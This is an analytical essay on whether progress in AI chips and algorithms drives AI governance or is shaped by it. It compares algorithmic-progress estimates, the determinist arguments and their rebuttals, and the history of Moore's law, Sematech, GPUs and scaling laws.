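# Does progress in AI hardware and algorithms drive governance, or does governance shape it?

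## The question, the two views and how a case can test them

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have made their systems more capable mainly by training them with more computing power, methods that use this power better, and more and better data. Over the same years, governments have restricted the sale of AI chips, passed laws that apply to models above a certain size, and decided where data centres may connect to the grid. AI companies have written their own safety rules, and in 2026 some paused parts of their training. People disagree about whether technical progress drives governance or governance drives technical progress.

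Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and that society adapts to it. A determinist about AI expects chips and algorithms to improve on roughly the same schedule whatever parliaments do, and sees most AI law as a late reaction. The opposing view, social shaping, holds that institutions and interests determine which technologies people develop, how and how fast. "Institutions" covers the laws, agencies, firms, markets and professional bodies that set rules and incentives for AI development. "Governance" covers only deliberate rules on AI development that a state makes, several states agree on or a laboratory imposes on itself. An investor who pays for a data centre therefore shapes AI progress without governing it, and evidence that money drives this progress would not by itself show that rules can drive it.

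The answer matters most for the timing of policy. If the determinists are right, governments can do little except prepare for systems that will arrive anyway. Otherwise, there may be moments when a rule can change which systems arrive, and a government that waits for certainty could miss them.

### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the computing power used to train AI systems, run them or do research on them. Its units are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or hours of chip time. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. For the largest models, this total has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts. Part of the growth comes from spending, as developers buy more chips and run them for longer. Another part comes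 from hardware progress, which increases the number of operations a chip performs per second, per dollar or per watt.

Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP this year, multiplies its training compute by five every year, and benefits from algorithmic progress of 3× a year. Next year's model uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but each operation now does the work of three, so effective compute is 15 times the starting figure. A year later the physical factor is 25, the algorithmic factor is 9 and the product is 225. Now suppose that a law freezes physical compute at 10²⁵ FLOP from the start. Effective compute still rises ninefold in two years. The law has removed most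 of the growth without ending it, and what remains depends entirely on the algorithmic figure. (In practice a freeze would probably slow the algorithms too, because researchers need compute for experiments and some methods pay off only in large training runs.)

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly, as the gain in capability that growth in training compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth from the output that extra labour and capital do not account for. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports published estimates ranging from 3× to 60× a year.

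The low end, 3×, comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), whose data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches the same figure by a different method. It starts with the price of running a model to a given benchmark score, which fell five- to tenfold a year. It then keeps only open models, so that competition between sellers does not distort the price, and divides out the falling cost of hardware. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares such figures and questions what they measure, with some reason, since one concerns the cost of running models and another the cost of training them.

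The high end comes from Aaron Scher, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. At each score level, he looked for models that used less training compute than any earlier model at that level, then calculated how fast this minimum fell. The median rate across levels was 16× a year and a weighted mean was 57×, which he rounds up to 60×.

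Much of the gap between 3× and 60× comes from differing definitions. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly others can reach a capability with less compute once someone has reached it. Followers have the advantage of knowing that the capability is possible, and they can train on the outputs of the pioneer's model, a practice called distillation. Frontier progress is the extra improvement in the best models that comes from better algorithms, for a given growth in compute. It is harder to measure because it requires knowing how an old method would have performed at a scale at which nobody ran it. Regulators need the catch-up figure if they are worried about dangerous capabilities spreading to many actors, and the frontier figure if they want to know how fast the leading laboratory is moving.

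Scher's data are also thin. His slopes for individual levels range from about 2× to about 30,000× a year, and a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two models that used a lot of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. When Scher removed both, the weighted mean fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter then forecast that the compute needed for a fixed score would fall about 13-fold over the following year, which Scher also thought quite likely. They agreed more on the number than on what it includes. Later models have probably had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and models that reason at length before answering shift some of the compute from training to use.

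Anson Ho, who led the 2024 work, has since raised his estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), on which he is also the first author, gives 6× from its main statistical model and roughly 10× from directly comparing models that match an older one's capability with less compute. His later literature review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives 10× as a best guess. Ho openly acknowledges weaknesses in this work. One of his models assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given moment, and Parker Whitfill has argued that this error could have inflated the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

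Some definitions of algorithmic progress give less than 3× a year. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), of which he was first author, compares the 22,000× ten-year gain implied by Ho's 2024 figure with 32× from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. For very small training runs, though, the algorithmic gain could be as little as 20×, less than the hardware gain.

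| Source | What the figure counts | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Better methods, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | none |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training compute, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models, net of hardware prices | 3× | none |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Compute needed for equal performance, after a 2024 study | no single figure | 2× to 6× |
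| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training compute | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training compute, post-training included | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI (Scher) | Catch-up, post-training included, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200×, around a forecast of 20× |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls a thousandfold in a little over six years. At a factor of 10 this takes three years, and at a factor of 60 about twenty months. *The Closing Window* concludes that legislators would have to keep lowering the thresholds in compute-based rules, and that such rules would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

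A steep and steady trend in measured algorithmic progress is not evidence that algorithms improve by themselves. The measure is a residual, and much of what it includes costs money. Ho thinks that better data may account for most of the measured gains, and companies buy that data. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, also contributes. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities for 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Data budgets and access to a rival's outputs depend on investment, contracts and law.

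### The determinist case

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the strongest recent statement of determinism. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley and argues that barriers people put in its path will "only delay the inevitable". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil have a stake in this view because they founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and they end the essay with a call for job applicants.

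Barnett and colleagues begin with simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were the dominant pattern in science and that single discoveries needed explaining. If several people make a discovery as soon as its prerequisites exist, no one of them mattered much. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. From the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue they infer that the compute to train a model at the level of GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

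They then compare the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. Both had irrigated agriculture, cities on a rectangular grid, currency, tax bureaucracies and standing armies. The authors conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies will find it.

The last step in the argument is that states cannot hold back a technology that brings quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. Barnett and colleagues grant that states have held back nuclear power and human cloning, but they note that nuclear power has substitutes and that cloning would take decades or centuries to bring benefits. Their examples of failed control are nuclear weapons, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and American controls on encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed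 within five years. They argue that AI promises gains in nearly every kind of work, so any country that abstains will fall behind, and competition leaves countries no real choice.

The argument from invention is weaker than it looks. Bell and Gray worked in the same country, under the same patent law and around the same telegraph business. When rivals share institutions, their inventing the same thing at about the same time fits social shaping just as well as determinism. The GPT-4 example takes the chips as given, but the two views disagree partly about whether those chips had to exist by 2020. The argument from competition is much harder to answer, although nuclear weapons support it less well than Barnett and colleagues assume. Nine states have them, but a number of others that could have built them did not. Barnett and colleagues also accept that control can delay a technology, which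 is a large concession for AI policy.

### Replies to the determinists

Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, answered the essay section by section in *Technocalvinism*, written for the Cosmos Institute. He starts with the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that separate civilisations all reached. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, even though the Maya had paved roads, one more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they lacked draught animals, but Drago rejects it because people could have pushed barrows. If he is right, a society can know of an efficient solution and have a use for it, yet not adopt it.

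He also objects that the thesis narrows over the course of the essay, from technology in general to technologies that confer a decisive advantage. Unless someone can identify these technologies in advance, defenders of the thesis can call any technology that people gave up indecisive after the fact, and no case could count against the claim. This objection applies more to the historical examples than to AI, because few governments now doubt AI's economic and military value.

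Drago argues that people can steer technology, and takes his examples from renewable energy, the Apollo programme and the AI industry itself. Governments subsidised renewable energy through the years when it could not compete with coal, and Apollo gave the integrated circuit an early market. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy would have paid better, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit on the promise of a billion dollars in donations. In all of these cases people brought a technology forward. Barnett and colleagues call something else impossible, which is for a society to forgo a decisive technology permanently, and none of the examples shows that. Drago also jibes that a company sure of the outcome would not need to recruit, but the company claims only to hasten the outcome.

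Matthijs Maas, who writes on AI governance and the history of technology, has collected examples of societies that took unusual technical paths. Cahokia was a complex, dominant and hierarchical society without writing, and Pacific island navigators used stick charts to memorise the sea. In *No True Scotland*, he considers the objection that such cases do not count because the societies were premodern. He tests several criteria for excluding them, including monuments, lasting art, the welfare of the people and resilience against enemies, and finds none defensible. The criterion he takes most seriously is contribution to the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner held that capitalism acts like a force field on technical change, making its path far more orderly in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. Maas replies that historians still disagree about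 whether industrialisation was caused by cheap coal, dense population, the printing press, a culture of improvement or something else, so nobody can say which earlier lines of development did not lead to it. This is a fair defence of using old evidence, but it does not answer Heilbroner's point about capitalism, and chipmakers and AI laboratories work under the kind of commercial pressure he had in mind. Maas grants that recent societies probably teach more.

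*Water Above the Ocean*, written by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts that technology largely determines what kind of society people live in, but denies that this excuses anyone. It argues that Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while in India independence displaced millions and hundreds of thousands died. A society that cannot choose the outcome may still have considerable influence over how it gets there, and a slower transition leaves more time to prepare.

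The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject determinism on other grounds in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". They stress the role of institutions in shaping AI's path and deny that AI is an agent in determining its own future, in a passage quoted by the critical post *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Narayanan's slides on the same argument, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish three stages: invention, which yields methods such as language models; innovation, which yields products such as an AI code editor; and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and adapt to them. As the technology publisher O'Reilly paraphrases the claim, adoption sets the pace of technological change, and economic, social and infrastructural limits slow adoption. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from a benchmark score that the economy will be automated. It helps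 less with compute and algorithms, because they belong mostly to the invention stage, and a determinist about invention could accept all of this.

### Competition and the scale of analysis

The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a reconciliation in 2015. He observed that scholars mostly used "technological determinism" as a term of abuse, and he treated it instead as a family of claims that place more weight on technology's tendencies to develop autonomously and to shape society. Someone can accept one tendency without the other, for example by believing that AI will transform society but that a handful of funding decisions brought it into being. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites Dafoe and distinguishes a strong form of determinism, in which technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change, from a weaker one, which admits feedback from society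 but still gives priority to technical momentum.

Dafoe argued that both camps can be right within limits, the most important being the scale of analysis. A historian who follows one laboratory for two years will find many choices, accidents and quarrels, but across all states over two centuries, most of the effects of these cancel out and the surviving states come to resemble each other.

Dafoe explained the resemblance by a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies differ in the technologies they adopt and in how they organise themselves around them, and some combinations yield more wealth and military force. Societies without these combinations lose wars and markets, or copy their rivals to avoid losing. Through repeated competition, the technologies that confer power spread everywhere, whatever the members of each society would have preferred. The mechanism requires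 competition between societies, but it doesn't require technology to have an inner logic. Dafoe regarded it as one instance of a wider theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which many kinds of pressure select among ways of combining technology and society. The wider theory also covers cases in which ideas or group interests decide the outcome, which are the cases the social-shaping school favours.

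Barnett and colleagues appeal to the same competitive pressure, but that pressure works only under certain conditions, so it gives less support to their certainty. Selection by competition takes time, and it should weaken where one actor has a long lead, where rivals are few and can monitor each other, or where an agreement binds all of them. A state that holds back for three years may lose nothing if its rivals cannot take advantage of the delay. A few companies in two countries do most of the work at the frontier of AI, so much depends on whether any of them could slow down without losing its position and, if not, whether the loss would come within months or decades.

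Competition also depends on expectations. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The same could happen in AI if each laboratory hurries because it believes that a rival will build the system regardless. Expectations can also provoke resistance, and Jedlička criticizes two recent scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe for including only the feedback that reinforces the trend.

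Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, apply a related idea to policy. They read one programmatic text each from MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms. They argue that all three treat the future as fixed unless their own remedy prevails, whether that is a global halt, free markets or community control, and that this shared belief narrows the range of policies governments take seriously. The evidence is slight, because it consists of only three texts and, as Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge, does not show how such ideas reach policymakers. Their notion of determinism is also rather loose, because almost every warning has the form "this will happen unless we act", and DAIR explicitly says that people can refuse to build a technology.

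### Four tests for a case

Training compute has risen steeply over the past decade, and so has the number of rules about AI. This correlation doesn't show that either caused the other, since any two things that grow over the same decade correlate. More compute may have prompted the rules, public money and permissive law may have helped compute grow, or something else, such as rivalry between the United States and China, may have pushed up both. When legislators base a threshold on the size of current models, the rule necessarily follows the trend in compute. The order of events can also mislead, because buyers who expect a ban will stock up on chips beforehand, and the ban then looks like a response to a surge that it caused.

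Single cases are more instructive, as long as we ask the same four questions about each. The first is what changed first. To answer it, we need the date when someone first changed a purchase, a design or a plan, and their reason for doing so. The date a law takes effect is a poor guide, for the reason just given.

Then one has to ask what would have happened otherwise. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life from an early point. Matt Clancy applies this thought experiment to human history and asks whether a replay would again produce steam engines, computers and the internet. Nobody can run the replay, so the answer will rarely be more than probable. The evidence has to come from plans that firms announced before the rule, countries that the rule did not reach, and the trend up to that date. Simultaneous invention also helps, because if three other teams were months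 behind, removing the first team would have changed little.

The third question is which feature of progress changed. Level is how capable systems eventually become, and pace is how soon they get there. Direction is which kinds of systems and methods people pursue, and distribution is who has access to the results. The determinist essay's thesis allows for effects on pace, so evidence of a delay doesn't contradict it, but a lasting change in level or direction would count against it. Dafoe's mechanism suggests that a rule will seldom hold down the level for long unless it also binds the main rivals. It leaves much more room for effects on pace, direction and distribution.

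The final question is whether the other side responded. A government that cuts the supply of chips may push engineers to find methods that need fewer of them, and those methods may lead the government to rewrite its rules. An observer who looks only at the first step will credit governance, but would credit technology after following the case for another year.

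## Chips before AI policy: Moore's law, state programmes and the graphics processor

Determinists usually cite Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts every year or two. It held for about half a century and made computing cheap enough for modern AI. It should be the strongest candidate for a computing trend that is independent of institutions.

### A law under constant revision

In 1965, Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chipmakers Fairchild Semiconductor and Intel, published a forecast of how many components a chip would hold. Chips then competed with circuits that workers wired by hand, so Moore asked how many components a chip should hold to make each component as cheap as possible. Packaging was the largest cost at the time, according to the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), and a fuller chip spread that cost over more components. But a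 larger chip was also more likely to contain a flaw in the silicon that made it useless. Cost per component therefore fell and then rose as chips grew, and the number of components at which it was lowest increased every year as manufacturing improved. From five data points, Moore inferred that this number would keep doubling annually and reach 65,000 by 1975.

That forecast came true, but the law later changed. *Establishing Moore's Law*, by the management scholar Ethan Mollick (2006), traces how. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years. He expected a new type of memory, the charge-coupled device, to use up the remaining gains from cleverer circuit layout by about 1980, after which progress would slow. The new memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and the slowdown came almost at once. Moore was wrong about the number of components but right about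 the new rate of growth. He had also left the years 1965 to 1968 off his graph because no chip from those years came close to the frontier. His colleague Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in 1977 without this qualification, which made growth look unbroken. Nobody Mollick spoke to could say where the popular doubling time of 18 months came from.

A forecast that people revise whenever the industry changes will always look accurate. But Mollick's own measurements show that memory chip density grew steadily enough to need an explanation, by about 31% a year from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, doubling every 26 months.

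### Japan's memory chips

Mollick's explanation is international competition, which the Japanese government helped to start. From 1976 to 1979 its trade ministry brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Mitsubishi for joint research on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), meaning chips with more than 100,000 components. The government paid a quarter of a billion dollars, 40% of the cost. The companies focused on improving manufacturing and on DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, which was simple to design and sold in enormous quantities.

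The results showed in the 64K generation of memory chips. American companies tried to get ahead by using techniques meant for the next generation, but they ran into technical trouble and fell behind schedule. In earlier years, so few firms could make a new chip that the whole market waited when they were late. This time, Japanese companies had simply improved their older designs and reached the market almost two years before most American firms. Texas Instruments and Motorola kept up only by hurriedly redesigning their chips at great expense. By 1983, Japanese firms held three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

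Production costs fell quickly with volume, so the first firms to sell a new chip could cut their prices before their rivals had sold any. A company that tried to skip a generation risked being late and losing as much as a slow one. Mollick concludes that this pressure kept the industry near the 26-month pace when American firms alone would have missed it. Dafoe's mechanism, in which competitors copy one another or lose, works here between companies. The VLSI programme probably sped up Japan's entry more than it caused it, since the companies paid most of the cost themselves, had a captive home market and could use production methods the industry had already standardised.

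### Sematech and its evaluations

The United States responded with a programme of its own. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the decline of American chipmakers might endanger national security. Fourteen of these companies formed a research consortium called Sematech in 1987 and 1988, and the Defense Department paid half of its $200 million annual budget. Flamm and Wang note in *SEMATECH Revisited* that a 1984 law had already relaxed antitrust rules for such consortia.

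Moore described Sematech's early years at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*. Sematech first planned to run its own production lines. Some members expected it to give them next-generation technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing, and the lines achieved little. The consortium then turned to the makers of manufacturing tools, many of them small firms with a single product, and helped them build more reliable machines. American companies regained market share in both chips and equipment. Moore gave Sematech part of the credit and said that Intel by then paid more tax every quarter than the whole federal contribution, which he put at about $850 million. That comparison is weak evidence of Sematech's effect, because Intel might have paid as much without it.

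Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, looked for firmer evidence in the research budgets of Sematech's members. Sematech might have committed its members to spend more on research that also benefits other firms, which would justify a subsidy, or it might merely have helped them avoid duplicating one another's work, which Irwin and Klenow thought would not. The abstract of their working paper of the same title reports that members cut their research spending by about $300 million a year, which supports the second explanation.

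Flamm and Wang obtained some of the same data and could not reproduce many of the published results. They found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of regressions and reported one coefficient at a hundred times its true size. They also found that 12 of the 71 firms in the sample did not make or design semiconductors. On a cleaner sample, some of their own estimates also showed a cut, of around 2% of sales in the long run. Estimates from other methods showed no significant effect, and adding data up to 1998 made the estimates less precise.

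Even a confirmed cut in spending would not prove that firms did less research. If ten firms each spend a dollar on the same project and then share the cost of doing it once, spending falls by nine dollars and they learn just as much. So these studies do not show whether chips improved faster. That was Sematech's intention, as its 1992 plan aimed to shorten the time between new generations of technology. Sematech's members also thought the consortium was worth the money, since they paid more than before after federal funding ended in fiscal 1996.

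### Roadmaps and expectations

Sematech helped lead the American industry association's technology roadmaps, which grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. These documents set out for suppliers what the industry would need and when. To shrink its transistors, a chipmaker needs new lithography machines, chemicals and masks from other companies, which have to begin work years ahead and will lose money if the rest of the chain is not ready. The historian Cyrus Mody, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, adds that Intel and its imitators had given up most long-range research, which passed to equipment makers, universities, consortia and governments. These organisations could not fully see one another's work, so they needed a common target, which the roadmap provided for almost every step of manufacturing. Another historian, David Brock, compares Moore's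 law to an act of Congress, because the industry's leading institutions in effect agreed to keep it in force.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had made a related argument in the 1990s. He complained that economists and sociologists treated Moore's law as a natural trajectory and studied only its effects. He thought it was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies that expect the next doubling on time invest heavily to avoid missing it, and their investment brings it about. Mody observes that even the heads of chip companies feel bound by the law because they believe their rivals are.

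The argument that chips improved rapidly because people expected them to is much stronger for the later decades than for the early ones. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. If he was right, ten years of rapid doubling came before the expectation.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly takes the opposite view, that the trend comes from the materials and people can do little to speed it up. In The Technium he points to an older curve, which implied that people would reach the Moon about a third of a century earlier than even space enthusiasts expected. This is an odd example for his argument, because two governments paid for the space race, and without their money the curve would have been wrong.

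Kelly's argument is stronger on materials. Expectations could not protect charge-coupled memories from radiation. Physical limits were also sometimes less restrictive than the industry had planned for. Engineers expected photolithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon, to reach its limit by the mid-1980s, and some firms developed expensive replacements that turned out to be unnecessary. Demand limited the roadmaps as well. When Sematech promoted a move to larger silicon wafers, toolmakers invested in the new equipment before chipmakers were willing to buy it, and some toolmakers blamed the consortium for starting too early.

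### The end of Dennard scaling

The clearest test came in the mid-2000s. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues had described how to shrink transistors without making chips hotter. A transistor's power use is roughly proportional to its capacitance times the square of its voltage times its switching frequency. If engineers shrink every dimension by 30%, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance and voltage also fall by 30%, and frequency can rise by about 40%. Each transistor then uses half as much power, so a chip with twice as many gives off the same heat.

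Eventually engineers could not lower the voltage further because transistors leaked too much current. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink and the same rise in frequency doubled the heat. Processor speeds therefore almost stopped rising, although chipmakers had strong commercial reasons to keep raising them and customers expected it. Transistors continued to shrink, however, and companies had to decide how to use them.

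Hooker (2020) explains in *The Hardware Lottery* why that decision mattered. While ordinary processors kept getting faster, nobody had much reason to design a specialised chip, which typically took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop and might be slower than the next general-purpose model. Once those gains ended, specialised and highly parallel chips became a better investment, and Nvidia was already selling a highly parallel chip, the graphics processor, in large numbers.

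### From games to neural networks

A graphics processing unit (GPU) draws images by performing the same simple calculation on many pixels at once. Neural networks learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. They mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which can also be split into many simple calculations done at once. Nobody designed the early GPUs for neural networks. In 2006 Nvidia replaced the separate graphics units on its chips with uniform, more flexible cores. Its programming framework, CUDA, let people use these cores for calculations unrelated to graphics. In 2008 the company added the high-precision arithmetic that scientists need.

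In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network called AlexNet on Nvidia gaming cards and entered it in ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest. Hwang (2018) writes in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that AlexNet was the first neural network in the contest and the first entry with an error rate below 25%. It learned from part of a collection of 14 million images that workers on an Amazon platform had labelled. Hwang argues that the same data would have been of little use earlier because computers were too slow.

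Without the AlexNet team, other people would probably have made the discovery soon afterwards. Hooker cites papers from 2004, 2006 and 2010 on running neural networks on GPUs, and a different team achieved strong results on images in 2011. The games market would have been much harder to replace, because earlier attempts to build parallel computers for AI had failed for lack of customers. DARPA, the research agency of the American military, funded the Connection Machine of 1985, whose manufacturer went bankrupt after the money ran out. Japan's government backed a "fifth-generation" computer in the same decade. Hooker notes that both machines suited programs built from logical rules, the dominant approach to AI at the time, but suited neural networks poorly. Japan's memory programme had aimed at a product with millions of waiting buyers, whereas the planners of these machines had to guess what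 AI would need.

DARPA began funding microelectronics research again in 2018, with $1.5 billion. Hooker thinks even sums of this size may be far too small, because chips made from new materials take 10 to 20 years to develop and industry spends much more.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. She calls this the hardware lottery, and her main example is the neural network. By her account, researchers invented backpropagation, the method by which a network learns from its errors, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with the layered design that later succeeded on images, but most of the field didn't take these networks seriously until decades later. Hooker attributes the delay largely to ordinary processors, which work through instructions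 in sequence and fetch data through one narrow channel. In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with four GPUs and two ordinary cores.

Software had similar effects. Until the mid-1990s students of AI learned LISP and Prolog, languages that handle logical rules well but neural networks badly. Hooker's recent example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's specialised AI chips. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on other hardware, and Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to model. Researchers could tell that hardware had held neural networks back only after suitable hardware became available.

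*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) objects that researchers can also direct the design of hardware. Chip designs since 2016 support this. In 2016 Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic, which is faster and precise enough for most AI work. In 2017 it added Tensor Cores, circuits that do little except multiply and add small tables of numbers. AMD added its own version in 2020 and Intel in 2022. Hooker accepted that chips were catching up with neural networks, and predicted that they would soon exploit networks in which many of the numbers are zero. Nvidia's 2020 chips did so, but only where at least two numbers in every group of four are zero.

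But redesigning chips around the winning algorithms makes it harder for other algorithms to succeed. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware built for transformers may lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which might be better in the long run. High-precision arithmetic has already suffered, as its speed on Nvidia's best chips has fallen since 2022, and AMD's top chip of 2025 was about 63 times faster at it than Nvidia's. The objection is therefore right about who has influence now, but most of Hooker's worry remains. Gamers' demand once decided which algorithms were practical, and chipmakers now build for the one family of algorithms that has succeeded commercially.

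### How fast Nvidia's chips improved

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) collects the specifications of 102 data-centre chips that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. It fits an exponential trend to each feature, once for all the chips and once for the fastest chip of each year.

| Feature | Growth per year, all chips | Doubling time, all chips | Doubling time, fastest chips |
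|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 62% | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
| 32-bit performance | 51% | 1.67 years | about 1.5 years |
| 64-bit performance | 20% to 40%, depending on design | 2.05 to 3.79 years | about 2 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years | 2.66 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years | 2.68 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 years | 3.39 years |
| Power | 5% | 15 years | 8.45 years |

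At the growth rates for all chips, 16-bit performance rises about 127-fold in ten years, memory size eightfold, price fourfold and power use 1.6-fold. Chips' calculating speed therefore increasingly outpaces the rate at which their memory can supply numbers, and some programs leave much of a chip idle. Because prices also rise, 16-bit performance per dollar grew more slowly, by 41% a year.

The performance of Nvidia's chips has grown almost as fast as that of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked. But Nvidia relied on higher power use, higher prices and more specialised designs. The switch to 16-bit arithmetic and then to Tensor Cores raised performance roughly tenfold, and a company can make such a switch only a few times. Power use has grown slowly partly because a standard expansion card can draw only about 300 watts, and most of the chips stay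 between 200 and 300. The fastest chips no longer follow that standard, and the top model of 2025 draws 1,100 watts.

These figures are theoretical maximums, and Del Sozzo and colleagues could not find launch prices for about a third of the chips. The results also depend heavily on which chips are included. Epoch AI, which included many other manufacturers' products and counted Tensor Cores separately, found that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year. Nvidia's preferred figure, a thousandfold gain in eight years, compares 16-bit arithmetic on an old chip with 4-bit arithmetic on a new one.

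### What institutions decided

Transistor counts were already climbing before Japan's ministry, Sematech or the roadmaps were involved, but these institutions later kept the growth regular. Without the VLSI programme, the 64K memory chip might have arrived up to two years later, a delay of slightly less than one doubling at the pace of the time, although Japanese firms would probably have entered the market eventually. The programme also moved most of the memory business to Japan, and Sematech probably helped bring some of the wider chip industry back to the United States. Each government was reacting to the other. Sematech borrowed from the VLSI programme, and in the mid-1990s Japan modelled new consortia on Sematech.

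Institutions mainly influenced the direction of chip development. The games market funded a parallel chip when research agencies could not sustain one, and Nvidia decided to open it to other programmers before there was much demand from AI. Without games, suitable hardware for neural networks would probably have arrived later, though perhaps not much later, because the end of Dennard scaling was pushing every chipmaker toward parallel designs by the mid-2000s. More recently, Nvidia has chosen how to divide each chip between AI and science, leaving little for science, and has slowed the connections on some chips to satisfy export rules.

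None of these institutions could change the physical limits of silicon. They could bring a chip generation forward or pay for a different design, but they could not lower the voltage of a leaking transistor. None of them was trying to govern AI either. Governments wanted exports and a secure supply of military electronics, companies wanted sales, and all of them wanted faster chips.

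## Rising training costs and the reorganisation of AI laboratories

In 2012, three researchers could train the best image-recognition network using gaming graphics cards. The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and some of the laboratories behind them have grown from small research groups into companies worth over a trillion dollars. A determinist would say that progress required this money and that laboratories had to reorganise to raise it. OpenAI has made much the same argument to explain each of its two changes of legal form.

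### Scaling laws

A scaling law describes how a model's errors fall as developers train it with more compute. For a language model, the usual measure of error is its loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss follows a power law, L = (C₀/C)^α. Here C is training compute, C₀ is a constant and α is about 0.05, provided that the developer enlarges the model and its data in suitable proportion. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 0.89, and the next tenfold increase removes another 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. (Later versions add a constant for the errors that no model can avoid.)

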